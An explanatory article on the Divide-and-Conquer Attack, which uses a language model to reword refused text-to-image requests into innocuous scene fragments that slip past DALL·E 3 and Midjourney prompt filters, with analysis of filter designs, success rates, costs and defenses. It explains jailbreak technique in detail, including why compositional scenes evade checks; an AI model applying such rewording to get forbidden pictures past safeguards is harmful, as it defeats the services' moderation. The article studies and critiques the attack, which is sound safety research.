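# The Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA) on text-to-image safety filters

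## How image generators screen requests, and where DACA came from

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Two of the best known in 2023 were OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, from the company of the same name. Both companies have rules about what their models may draw and enforce them with safety filters, which refuse a request or withhold a finished picture. The Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA) is a method for getting forbidden pictures past such filters. It uses a language model, an AI system that writes text, to reword a request that the filter would refuse. The reworded version, called an adversarial prompt, describes the parts of the picture separately in harmless-looking terms, and the forbidden meaning appears only when the image model draws them together.

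Deng and Chen (2023) introduced the method in *Divide-and-Conquer Attack* and tested it against both services. They targeted prompt-level moderation, which checks the text of a request before the service makes a picture. DALL·E 3 had both this and image-level moderation, which checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

### A request's path through DALL·E 3

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, a safety report dated 3 October 2023, describes the checks a request went through before the user received an image. Most people used the model through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. If a user asked for a watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline, for example, ChatGPT wrote the prompt that went to DALL·E 3.

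The crudest check is a blocklist, a list of words and names that trigger a refusal. OpenAI kept blocklists in several categories, drawing on its experience with DALL·E 2, the previous model, and on requests from early users. A request for the Seattle skyline passes because neither "Seattle" nor "skyline" is listed. A blocklist matches text without interpreting it, so it cannot separate a medical illustration from pornography when both requests contain the same word. It also misses any request that avoids the listed words.

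A text classifier estimates whether the whole message breaks the rules, so it can catch a bad request that contains no banned word. But it checks only the text. OpenAI's testers found that early versions of DALL·E 3 were vulnerable to what the company calls "visual synonyms", harmless words for something that looks like the forbidden content. OpenAI wrote that these "point to a weakness of input classifiers" and took them as an argument for several layers of checks.

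ChatGPT was another layer. It could refuse a request or rewrite the prompt before DALL·E 3 received it. Rewriting was partly meant to produce better pictures. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for customers who used DALL·E 3 through the Azure cloud service, shows a six-word prompt about Seattle expanded into a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Rewriting also moderated requests by removing the names of public figures, replacing branded objects with generic ones and filling in attributes of people whom the user had left vague. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* described the result as "a stealth moderation system". Users could not opt out. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, one user reported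 that adding an instruction not to revise the prompt had no effect.

A language model can take into account context and how the parts of a request fit together, so it screens requests much better than a word list. But it has to assess the image before it has been generated. Its rewriting can also introduce errors. In an example from OpenAI, the rewriting step added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens in a scene of tiny potato kings.

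The order of these steps varied by product. According to Microsoft, Azure rewrote the prompt first, then used a content filter to check the prompt and, where applicable, the image.

The image model then starts from random noise and refines it in steps toward an image that fits a numerical representation of the prompt. This stage does not separately check whether the rules are being followed. Any restraint comes from the training data, from which OpenAI removed the most explicit sexual and violent pictures. OpenAI filtered less broadly than it had for DALL·E 2, partly because the broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

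Only the last check examines the picture itself. For this check, OpenAI built an image classifier for "racy" content, meaning nudity and sexual material. To get training examples easily, the company first ran a text filter over the prompts and used the results to label the pictures they produced. These labels were unreliable because a prompt flagged as unsafe could still produce a safe picture, so OpenAI had to clean the data with a tool that examined the images.

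The first classifier also missed small details. It caught 1.6% of a test set of 64 offending pictures, many of which had only a small offensive region. After retraining, and with three overlapping crops of each picture instead of one, it caught 78.1%. On another test set, the final version caught 88.1% of racy pictures and wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless ones, so image checks produce false refusals too.

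The card also describes an image classifier for public figures. Neither of these two classifiers was designed to catch violence, discrimination or copyrighted characters, all of which appeared in Deng and Chen's test requests.

In one of its own tests, OpenAI ran the launch version on 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image-generation component, which includes the output classifier, refused another 29.0%. Only 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one. Nearly half of the refusals therefore came after ChatGPT had let the request through, so a prompt that passes the text check may still not produce the requested picture.

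OpenAI notes that ChatGPT and the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, had different safeguards in some cases. Deng and Chen mainly used the API, so the rates they measured may not hold for someone typing into ChatGPT, even though API requests also went through automatic rewriting.

### Midjourney's move away from banned words

Midjourney relied on its blocklist for longer, and the list became notorious. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), following a report in MIT Technology Review, listed "placenta", "fallopian tubes" and "cervix" among the banned words. Some users who tried them temporarily lost access. The word ban was supposedly a temporary measure against shocking or gory images.

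Two months later, The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) found similar problems. Midjourney would draw a stethoscope but not a speculum, an instrument used in gynecological examinations. It also refused when Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, requested a fun picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. The list also let through much of what it was meant to block. When Rockwell changed the spelling of one refused medical phrase, she got pictures with nudity and injuries. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that the approach gives "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

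In March 2023, fake photographs of Donald Trump being arrested spread on social media. Midjourney responded by blocking the word "arrest". The Decoder noted in *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system* that the word has plenty of innocent uses.

Midjourney released version 5.1 of its image model on 2 May 2023 (Willison, 2023, *Midjourney 5.1*). With that release, it replaced its word bans, for older versions of the model too, with an "AI moderator" that judged words in context. A quick scan checked every prompt. If the scan raised an alert, the user could object, and a more powerful AI system then reviewed the objection. Users had 25 objections a day, and successful ones did not count against the limit. The company hoped to give people "an almost 100% chance of getting innocent prompts through".

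That promise concerns false refusals. It does little about harmful prompts that the filter misses, because the stronger system reviewed only prompts that the quick scan had already flagged. An adversarial prompt that looked harmless to the quick scan never reached the stronger system.

The new moderator still drew complaints about blocking harmless requests. In 2024 a reporter asked for a picture of Joe Biden and Donald Trump shaking hands, and Midjourney refused. GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics* quotes the refusal: "Our AI moderator thinks this prompt is probably against our community standards." Deng and Chen tested Midjourney V6 around the same time, so they very likely faced some form of the AI moderator rather than the old word list.

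Less is known about how Midjourney checks finished pictures. In April 2023 it had people review the results of an automated first check, and its founder, David Holz, told The Intercept that he was testing algorithms to replace the reviewers.

### Why services check the text first

Services prefer to filter text largely because it takes less computation. An image filter can check a picture only after the service has generated it. Deng and Chen say that refusing a prompt saves the computation needed to generate an image, and that text is usually much smaller than an image, so a text filter handles large volumes of requests more efficiently.

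Howe was comparing prompt bans with fixing the model itself. A company could go through the training set and remove or rebalance sexualized pictures, or make similar corrections midway through training. Both are slow and expensive. Howe said companies do the cheapest and quickest thing instead: "They lock down the prompts."

Cost also shaped the design of the text checks. Midjourney capped objections because the second review was, in its words, "quite expensive". At least in 2023, the best available check was too expensive to run on every prompt.

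### The paper and its claim to novelty

Yimo Deng and Huangxun Chen developed DACA at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where Deng, of Northeastern University in Shenyang, was a research intern. They posted the first version of their paper on arXiv, a public repository of research papers, on 12 December 2023, ten weeks after the date on OpenAI's system card. They posted revisions on 11 February, 14 March and 23 November 2024. The paper's title and some of its reported success rates changed between versions, with three titles across the four, so its figures are hard to interpret without knowing which version they came from.

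The idea for DACA came from DALL·E 3, where OpenAI had put a language model between the user and the image model to improve prompts. Deng and Chen reasoned that if a language model is good at rewriting text to suit an image model, it might also be good at rewriting a forbidden request to get past a filter.

Attacks on image filters existed before DACA. Rando and colleagues figured out how the filter worked in Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, and got past it by padding prompts with extra detail. Their method was largely manual and did poorly against DALL·E 2. Other researchers automated the search. Maus and colleagues looked for nonsense strings that would make a model draw a chosen kind of object. SneakyPrompt, an attack on DALL·E 2, altered parts of the prompt by trial and error, querying the service repeatedly to see what got through.

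Nonsense prompts can get past a simple filter because an image model turns text into numbers before it draws, and a made-up string may land numerically close to a forbidden concept while matching no word on any list. The final version of the paper argues that filters containing a language model are harder to get past, since they can check whether a prompt makes sense as well as whether it is safe. Gibberish fails the first check. DACA's prompts are fluent English and read like ordinary, if wordy, descriptions of a scene, so the filter can't refuse them for incoherence.

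Deng and Chen also claim to be the first to use language models to write adversarial prompts against the filters of leading text-to-image services. They stress that the attacker needs no skill beyond writing instructions in plain language and, unlike with SneakyPrompt, no access to the image service while preparing a prompt.

The use of harmless words in place of forbidden ones was already known by December 2023. OpenAI had named visual synonyms as a weakness, and its testers had produced images of recognizable public figures by using words that hinted at them instead of their names. DACA's contribution was to automate the substitution and extend it from single words to whole scenes with several people and objects.

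DALL·E 3 has been retired, so nobody can rerun Deng and Chen's DALL·E 3 experiments on the service they tested. OpenAI gave developers notice on 14 November 2025 and removed the model from its API on 12 May 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. Microsoft had already retired it on Azure on 4 March. OpenAI was due to remove the last official DALL-E tool from ChatGPT on 30 August, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*, though ordinary ChatGPT users had by then moved to newer image models. One of the suggested replacements, gpt-image-1, also had a shutdown date, 23 October 2026.

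## How harmless descriptions can add up to a forbidden picture

Deng and Chen count an attack as successful if the filter blocks the original prompt but allows a reworded version, and the resulting picture resembles the one the original would have produced without a filter. An early version of their paper states the conditions as F(p) = 1, F(p′) = 0 and a picture M(p′) that closely resembles M(p), where M is the image model, F is its filter (with 1 meaning blocked), p is the original prompt and p′ is the reworded one.

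A prompt counts as an attack only if it gets past the filter and produces the forbidden picture. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A request for a bowl of fruit gets past the filter but produces the wrong picture, while the original request would produce the forbidden picture if the filter didn't refuse it. The definition also depends on the particular filter, so rewording a prompt that a service would have accepted anyway is not an attack.

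Resemblance is hard to check directly because the service refuses p, so no one sees M(p). Deng and Chen instead compared the new picture with the text of the original prompt. They used CLIP, a model that turns texts and pictures into lists of numbers, and measured how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction. A high score means that the picture fits the words, but not necessarily that it breaks a rule. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for a similar problem, counting a success only if the picture contains everything the prompt asked for and is also harmful.

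### The method, with a harmless example

DACA's language model splits the intended picture into elements, such as the people and their surroundings, describes each one neutrally, and joins the descriptions into one prompt.

Suppose a filter banned "surprise birthday party". A prompt could instead describe balloons in a living room, people crouching behind a sofa and someone opening the front door. None of these details has to mean a party. The balloons could be left over from last week, the people could be playing hide-and-seek, and people open front doors all the time. But the image model draws all the details in one scene, and anyone who looks at the picture will recognize a surprise party.

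Deng and Chen showed the same effect by giving DALL·E 3 one of their adversarial prompts a sentence at a time, through ChatGPT. The picture became more similar to the original request as they added sentences, though this was a single example.

### The argument against filtering prompts

Deng and Chen don't set out their case against prompt filters as a formal argument, but it comes down to four premises:

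1. Some harm lies in a combination of things that are harmless separately.
2. Many different texts produce much the same picture.
3. A filter recognises only some of those texts.
4. A language model can find others cheaply.

If all four are true, a prompt filter will still let some forbidden pictures through, even after its owner has blocked every known wording.

There is good evidence that ordinary things can make a harmful picture when they appear together. Zhang and colleagues collected 51 pairs of such things. A syringe and some white powder, for example, suggest drug use. The researchers wrote 5,851 prompts that asked for such pairs in plain language, without DACA's disguise. They ran the prompts through FLUX.1, a recent image model, without an added filter. It produced the harmful combination for more than 98% of them, according to an automated classifier that the researchers had checked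 against human judgment.

Some harmful scenes are easier to divide than others. Deng and Chen use this to explain why their pictures of violence, crime and discrimination matched the original requests better than their bloody or erotic pictures did. Violence is an interaction between an attacker and a victim. A prompt can describe the two people separately, and the violence appears only when the image model puts them together. Blood is a single element, so any picture that contains it contains the sensitive content. In the birthday example, dividing the scene gets around a ban on parties but not a ban on balloons, because the balloons still have to be in the picture.

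Deng and Chen attribute the gap to how coarsely they divided their scenes and suggest a finer division might work for more categories. That seems doubtful for blood. The blood still has to appear however finely the language model divides the scene, so the prompt has to ask for it under another name. OpenAI had already described this "visual synonym" trick, which relies on substitution. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern across ten image models. The models avoided the harmful picture more often for sexual content and restricted goods, which are easy to see, than for harassment and hate speech, where the harm rarely comes from a single object.

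Deng and Chen attribute the attack's success to the many ways of describing a given visual effect, only some of which the filter covers. The attack also needs an image model good enough to turn an unusual description into the right picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, drew both of the requested things for only 49% of Zhang and colleagues' prompts, while FLUX.1 did so for 99%. The older model looked safer because it avoided the harmful combination 59% of the time. But among its pictures that did contain both things, only 15% avoided harm, so most of its apparent safety came from failing to draw what was requested. DACA's long, piecemeal prompts should therefore work better as image models improve.

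Filters differ in how many of these texts they recognise. Deng and Chen describe a filter as a boundary between allowed and refused texts. Training never puts that boundary in exactly the right place, and adversarial prompts fall between the learned boundary and the correct one. That gap can be fairly small. NSFW-T, a text filter that Zhang and colleagues tested, caught 83% of their harmful prompts. However, its accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 35% of the safe ones, so some of its success came from flagging many prompts of both kinds. A filter can also learn to recognise this style of attack. In *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2024) trained a small classifier that detected DACA-style prompts well, even in their full, wordy form.

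DACA shows that a language model can find other wordings cheaply, at a few cents per prompt by Deng and Chen's estimate. But the service can use a language model too, and Deng and Chen acknowledge that progress in language models strengthens both attack and defense. The argument also depends on these prompts being expensive to detect, and the low cost of writing them doesn't establish that.

### All the parts arrive in one prompt

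The main objection is that the prompt must contain enough information to produce the forbidden picture, since the image model produces the picture from it. The model fills in the rest from its training, and random noise settles the details. The filter gets the same description but fails to infer what the picture will look like. A person who read about the balloons, the crouching people and the door would know what the picture shows without seeing it.

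Language models have become good at inferring a picture from a description of its parts. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, tested this with a task from cognitive psychology. A typical item describes a capital D turned 90 degrees to the left, with a capital J attached to the bottom. The answer is an umbrella. They gave 60 such written items, 48 of them new, to 100 people and a range of language models. People averaged 2.85 out of 5. GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65, while GPT-4.1 and other older models did worse than people.

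With reasoning set to minimal, GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.04, well below the human average. A model that can infer the picture when it reasons at length may therefore miss it in a quick scan like the one Midjourney ran on every prompt.

Naming a shape is much simpler than judging whether a scene breaks a rule. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of judgment more directly in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, though with pictures instead of text. They built sets of pictures that are harmless one at a time but tell a harmful story together, and asked moderation systems to judge each set as a whole. The test had 287 harmful sets and 287 safe ones.

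| System | Harmful sets caught | Safe sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 33% |
| MiShield-8B, trained for the task | 92% | 10% |

All four systems received every part of each set, but their results were very different. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's moderation service, which takes one picture at a time, so the researchers had to tile each set into a single image. Tiling also lowered GPT-5.4's catch rate, to 59%, but most of the gap between the two remains. Claude caught nearly all the harmful sets but also flagged a third of the safe ones, which would mean many false refusals on a real service. MiShield, a small model that Lv and colleagues trained on examples of the problem, wrongly flagged far fewer safe sets while catching almost as many harmful ones. But its test examples came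 from the same collection as its training examples, which makes the task easier.

A system trained to reject a combination can easily learn to reject one of the parts instead. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) addresses this problem in a related setting, where a user sends a picture with a question and only the two together are harmful. Each picture appears in the training data twice, once with a harmful question that the model should refuse and once with a harmless question that it should answer, so the model can't get both right by refusing the picture. A prompt filter could learn in the same way from pairs of prompts that both include balloons and a sofa, where only one adds up to a party.

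Such training works less well on new pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained two image detectors on their harmful pairs. One caught 91% of harmful pictures when the pairs had appeared in training and 68% when they hadn't. The other's rate fell from 85% to 70%. So the detectors had learned something general about harmful combinations, but they had also memorised particular ones. New combinations keep appearing, because a meme or a news event can give a pair of ordinary objects a new meaning.

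### Mosaic prompts

The objection would fail if the filter never received all the parts together. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack on language models, called mosaic prompts. The user asks for each part in a separate conversation and combines the answers afterwards. For the surprise party, the user would request pictures of balloons, people crouching and an opening door in separate sessions, then combine them in a photo editor.

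A forbidden result w can be made of permitted pieces e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that says how they fit together, so that w = S(e₁, …, eₙ). The filter correctly finds nothing wrong with each piece, because it checks that piece without the others or S. Even a filter that understood each piece perfectly would do no better than one that looked for banned words. A filter could refuse every piece that might belong to something harmful, but that would rule out most of what people use these models for. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) automates the attack by having one language model split up a question and combine the answers from another. It also describes a defense that guarantees a limit on how much forbidden information leaks out, but makes the model less useful.

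However, mosaic prompts require more of the user, who, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, has to know S and which pieces to ask for. For example, every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but someone who can request them in the right order already has the text.

With DACA, the image model combines the parts, so the attacker doesn't need to know how to compose a scene or edit a photograph. But the whole description has to pass through the filter at once, which a mosaic prompt avoids. Deng and Chen also demonstrated sending the description one sentence at a time, much like a mosaic, but in a single conversation. A filter would therefore have every part if it read the whole conversation, though it would miss the connection if it read only the latest message.

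### A limit in principle or a weak filter?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some prompts can get past any filter that runs much faster than the language model it protects. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that lets anyone seal a message quickly but makes opening it take a long computation. The attacker seals a harmful instruction inside an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to open it, but the filter doesn't, so the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

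Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. More importantly for DACA, the proof needs a hidden message, whereas DACA's prompts are plain English that a person can read and picture in a few seconds. However, both the proof and the attack require the filter to do less computation than the model it protects. Otherwise, the service could generate the picture privately and look at it.

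DACA is therefore best understood as exposing a weakness in particular filters. The filters that Deng and Chen beat received all the parts of the scene but didn't put them together, and later systems are much better at this, at least when they have time to reason. Mosaic prompts are stronger evidence of a limit in principle, because even a filter that interprets a request perfectly can't recover parts that aren't in it.

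A narrower limit does apply to DACA, because some descriptions fit both an innocent picture and a forbidden one. Given a prompt that describes balloons, a sofa and people crouching behind it, for example, the image model might draw a surprise party or a game of hide-and-seek, depending on the random noise it starts from. A better prompt filter can detect that both are possible, but it can't predict which one the model will draw. It must either block the prompt and risk a false refusal, or let it through and leave the decision to a check on the finished picture.

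## What the reported success rates and costs measure

Deng and Chen's headline figures are bypass rates, meaning the share of adversarial prompts, or of attempts with them, that the filter doesn't refuse. A bypass rate measures how often the attack produced an image, but not what the image showed. A service also needs the harmful-image rate, which is the share of attempts that give the user a rule-breaking image. There is less evidence on that rate, and the reported figures are much lower.

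### The test

*Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*, the final version of Deng and Chen's paper (November 2024), gives the most complete account of the tests. They wrote 100 prompts, about 20 in each of five categories: violence, blood, crime, discrimination and erotic content. They first confirmed that the image services consistently refused all 100, so every bypass in the results is a request that would otherwise have failed.

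Six language models each served as the backbone model, which does the rewording. They were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and four Chinese models, Spark V3.0, ChatGLM-turbo, Qwen-14B and Qwen-Max. Together they produced 3,600 adversarial prompts, six per backbone model for each original prompt.

Deng and Chen submitted each of the 3,600 prompts to DALL·E 3 once, which they call a one-time attack. Then they picked 180 prompts that had worked and submitted each ten more times, which they call a re-use attack.

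The Midjourney test was far smaller. To save time and money, the researchers used only GPT-4's prompts and submitted 25 of them, five from each category. For the re-use attack, they kept five prompts and ran each ten times.

### Getting past the filter

These are the bypass rates with GPT-4 as the backbone model:

| Category | DALL·E 3, one-time | DALL·E 3, re-use | Midjourney V6, one-time | Midjourney V6, re-use |
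|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 86% | 85% | 80% | 90% |
| Blood | 65% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Crime | 92% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Discrimination | 87% | 85% | 80% | 90% |
| Erotic content | 44% | 75% | 40% | 80% |
| Mean | 74.8% | 83% | 64% | 84% |

Qwen-Max did slightly better against DALL·E 3, with 76.6% in the one-time attack (76.7% in the abstract) and 98% on re-use. The abstract gives only these best results. The one-time rate averaged 64% across all six backbone models and was 46.8% for the smallest, Qwen-14B.

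The mean success rates also combine categories with very different results. GPT-4's prompts got past DALL·E 3 92% of the time for crime, above the mean, but only 44% of the time for erotic content, far below it. Deng and Chen attribute the gap to stricter rules on sexual material, and crime scenes are also easier to divide into innocent parts.

Midjourney's 64% means that 16 of 25 prompts passed. Even if those 25 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 80%, which includes DALL·E 3's 74.8%. The sample is therefore too small to support Deng and Chen's suggestion that Midjourney scrutinizes prompts more strictly. Within a category, a single prompt changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

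The figures in the March 2024 version were higher. Deng and Chen claimed in its abstract that the success rate was "above 85%" for DALL·E 3 and "exceeds 75%" for Midjourney. The first figure probably combines one-time and re-use attacks, because the one-time average in that version was 80.4%. By November that average had fallen to 64%, although the number of prompts, the six backbone models and Qwen-Max's 98% on re-use were unchanged. Deng and Chen had reorganized the method by then and may have generated new prompts, but they don't explain the drop.

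The re-use rates leave out the earlier failures. Deng and Chen chose the 180 prompts for the quality of their pictures, so every one had already passed the filter once. This selection dropped most of the erotic prompts that didn't pass, which helps to explain why GPT-4's rate for erotic content rose from 44% to 75% even though the attack hadn't become better at producing prompts that pass.

The re-use attack measures how consistently a filter treats the same text, so the 98% figure is not the chance that a new request will get through. Half of the re-used prompts passed all ten times, and the rest passed at least six times out of ten. Deng and Chen attribute the variation to the language model inside the filter, which can classify the same prompt differently from one day to the next. Re-usable prompts are a problem for a service because one person can find a working prompt and share it with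 thousands of others.

Deng and Chen write in their introduction that their method outperforms older attacks that replace individual words, but they didn't run any of those attacks on their 100 prompts. They also didn't test ordinary paraphrases written by a language model, so it's unclear how much of the bypass rate comes from dividing the scene and how much comes simply from rewording the prompt.

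### From bypass to harm

For the March 2024 version, Deng and Chen had volunteers assess pictures from the re-use attack. The volunteers judged about half of the pictures harmful, though the share was much lower for bloody pictures than for other categories. They also rated how well each picture matched the original request, from 1 (minimal relevance) to 5 (strong relevance), and most scores fell between 2.5 and 3.

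Deng and Chen also had GPT-4 review the pictures. They asked it whether each one was suitable for exhibition, which is a broader question than whether it breaks a service's rules. GPT-4 flagged more than half of the pictures from DALL·E 3 and fewer of those from Midjourney. Deng and Chen thought Midjourney handled the long prompts less well, so more of the intended content was lost.

The final version leaves out both reviews, so a reader could easily mistake the bypass rates for the rate of harmful pictures. For example, out of 100 adversarial prompts written by GPT-4, about 75 get past DALL·E 3's filter. If half of the resulting pictures are harmful, about 37 of the 100 attempts succeed.

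Even 37 is probably too high for an ordinary one-time attack. The volunteers saw only pictures from re-used prompts, which Deng and Chen had selected because their first pictures were good. A one-time attack also includes prompts that pass the filter but produce vague or harmless pictures.

A copyright test in the March version is an extreme case. Deng and Chen asked for pictures of ten protected cartoon characters and pictures in the styles of ten artists. GPT-4's prompts passed 98% of the time in both groups, but the prompts for styles achieved less. When GPT-4 reviewed the pictures, it was significantly less likely to find a problem with those imitating the artists' styles, which are hard to put into words.

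In the final version, the only remaining measure of the pictures is the CLIP similarity score. If E(I) is CLIP's list of numbers for the new picture and E(p) its list for the original prompt, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(E(I), E(p)) = E(I) · E(p) / (‖E(I)‖ ‖E(p)‖)

The maximum score is 1, but real pictures score far lower, even against their own prompts. To get a reference value, Deng and Chen wrote 100 harmless prompts that the services accepted and scored each picture against its prompt. The average was 0.274. Pictures from the re-use attack scored near or above this value. Pictures from the one-time attack scored lower, which is another reason to think that 37 is too high.

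A more basic problem is that the score covers everything in the request. If someone asks for a surprise birthday party in a living room with a blue sofa, a picture of the empty room and the sofa could score fairly well because it matches much of the request, even though it doesn't show a party. Deng and Chen also don't report how an unrelated picture would score, so it's hard to know how far above chance 0.274 is. In the March version, the re-use pictures scored close to the reference value, yet the volunteers found about half of them harmless.

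### Later tests by other researchers

The first re-test broadly confirmed the bypass rates. In *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested DACA on six image models, using 100 prompts of their own. On average, 66% of DACA's prompts passed. The rate on DALL·E 3 was 84%, somewhat higher than Deng and Chen's figures.

DACA's average success rate of 66% across six models is weak evidence of how well the filters work. Its worst results were 30% on DALL·E 2 and 2% on Hunyuan, a Chinese model. Huang and colleagues attribute both to the length of DACA's prompts, which sometimes exceeded 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). DALL·E 2 accepted at most 1,000 tokens and Hunyuan 256. DACA scored 100% on SDXL, an open model, but so did every other attack in the comparison. It averaged 88% on the remaining three models, which include DALL·E 3.

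In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) measured harm as well as bypass, and used a much newer backbone model, GPT-5.4. They tested 150 harmful prompts on three versions of Stable Diffusion, with one of two open text filters in front. DistilBert-NSFW is a small text classifier, and ShieldGemma is a language model trained for moderation. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-2 as a commercial service. Two image classifiers judged the pictures. The ranges below cover both classifiers and, for the open filters, all three image models.

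| System | Prompts that passed | Unsafe on the first picture | At least one unsafe in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBert-NSFW with Stable Diffusion | 34% | 2–9% | 6–12% |
| ShieldGemma with Stable Diffusion | 59% | 9–15% | 11–17% |
| GPT-image-2 | 93% | 0–2% | 2–13% |

GPT-image-2 had the highest bypass rate but the lowest rate of unsafe first pictures. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests a sample of 45 prompts. If so, 42 prompts passed the filter, and at most one of them produced an unsafe picture on the first try. Li and colleagues explain that DACA's prompts keep enough of the text to pass the filter but lose the visual idea that the image model needs.

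With the open filters, 6% to 27% of the prompts that passed produced an unsafe first picture, while Deng and Chen's volunteers put the figure at half. Part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts, since four-fifths of Li and colleagues' prompts asked for adult content, which was already DACA's weakest category. Automatic classifiers also miss things a person would notice.

Another team's results add to the doubts about the CLIP similarity score. DACA's pictures from Stable Diffusion had average scores between 0.244 and 0.266, not far below Deng and Chen's reference value of 0.274, even though most of the pictures were safe. The comparison is only approximate because the two teams may have used different versions of CLIP.

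*Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026) reports that DACA's success rate against DALL·E 3, as measured by image classifiers, was about 15% in one-time attacks and 5% to 9% on re-use. These rates are less than half of the 37% from the rough sum. But two of the paper's three prompt sets, I2P and UnsafeDiffusion, consist of prompts that real users posted online, many of them mild or unclear. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 32% of the pictures from I2P prompts and 46% of those from UnsafeDiffusion prompts were harmful, so even a perfect attack would get a low score on these sets.

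*T2I-RiskyPrompt* built a set of 6,432 prompts, keeping only those that had produced the intended harmful content in two image models. With these stronger prompts, attacks that use a language model, including DACA, often produced harmful pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 protected by a text classifier. The paper counted an attack as successful if either of two pictures was harmful. The low rates reported elsewhere depend heavily on which prompts the testers start with and how many pictures they allow, so they don't mean that DACA rarely works.

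The success rates also depend on how often the same requests would have succeeded without the attack. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested seven image models on a different kind of harm, in which an innocent-looking picture contains harmful writing, for instance on a classroom whiteboard. In a set of 50 requests to GPT Image 1.5, DACA succeeded 28% of the time and asking directly succeeded 24% of the time, a difference of two requests. In a second set of 100, the rates were 24% and 21%. Across all seven models, DACA's average lead was three to four percentage points.

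This task was unfair to DACA, which divides up a visual scene and does nothing to make writing legible. But without direct requests for comparison, 28% would have looked like a moderate success for the attack, even though nearly all of it reflected how often the image model complies without the attack.

### What an attack costs

Deng and Chen estimate that one adversarial prompt costs $0.035 with GPT-4, or about 28 prompts per dollar. With Qwen-14B, they get 83 prompts per dollar.

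The March version gave the second figure, for Qwen-14B, as 1,000 prompts per dollar. The newer figure of 83 is much more plausible. Both versions list Qwen-14B's price as $0.001 per 1,000 tokens, so 1,000 prompts per dollar would leave about 1,000 tokens for each prompt, including all the instructions to the backbone model and its intermediate answers. At 83 per dollar, each prompt could use about 12,000 tokens. This is more consistent with the GPT-4 figure of $0.035, which would buy between 6,000 and 12,000 tokens at the prices in the paper.

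Deng and Chen's paper probably has a misplaced decimal point in its GPT-4 prices. It lists $0.003 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.006 per 1,000 output tokens, but when OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged ten times as much for the standard version, $0.03 and $0.06. If Deng and Chen used that version, each prompt cost about $0.35.

These are also costs per attempt, and many attempts fail. If 37% of attempts produce a harmful picture, the rewording costs about 9 cents per harmful picture at the paper's GPT-4 price and 95 cents at OpenAI's launch price. At the 15% success rate from the later DALL·E 3 test, it costs 23 cents and $2.33. The image service's fee is extra. Each prompt took about 65 seconds on average when Huang and colleagues measured it.

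The attack is cheap even at the highest of these figures, and a smaller model makes it cheaper. Qwen-14B has a lower bypass rate than GPT-4, but each prompt that gets past DALL·E 3 costs under 3 cents, compared with 47 cents for GPT-4 at its launch price. Once a prompt works, anyone who has a copy can reuse it without paying for the rewording.

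## What prompt checks can and cannot do, and how vendors responded

Deng and Chen considered two defenses against their attack. A service could summarize a wordy prompt before checking it, or it could check the generated image. They expected summarizing to fail and checking images to cost too much.

### Summarizing a prompt before checking it

DACA makes a prompt longer because it replaces one short request with several neutral descriptions. Summarizing the prompt removes some of the added length, and Deng and Chen report that summarized prompts still got past the filter more than 95% of the time, though they lost some visual detail. They don't say how many prompts they summarized, how they did it or which service they tested. Their figure is also higher than the one-time bypass rate of any of their backbone models, the best of which averaged 76.6%. Unless summarizing made the prompts look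 even more innocent, Deng and Chen must have started with prompts that had already got past the filter.

In December 2024, Cooper and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They built a dataset called ATTIP from Deng and Chen's 100 forbidden requests and 900 harmless prompts from DiffusionDB, a large public collection. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword all the forbidden requests and half of the harmless prompts in DACA's style. They dropped 58 cases where it refused or couldn't follow the template and set two prompts aside as examples, which left 940. Without the reworded harmless prompts, a classifier could do well by flagging everything that sounded like DACA.

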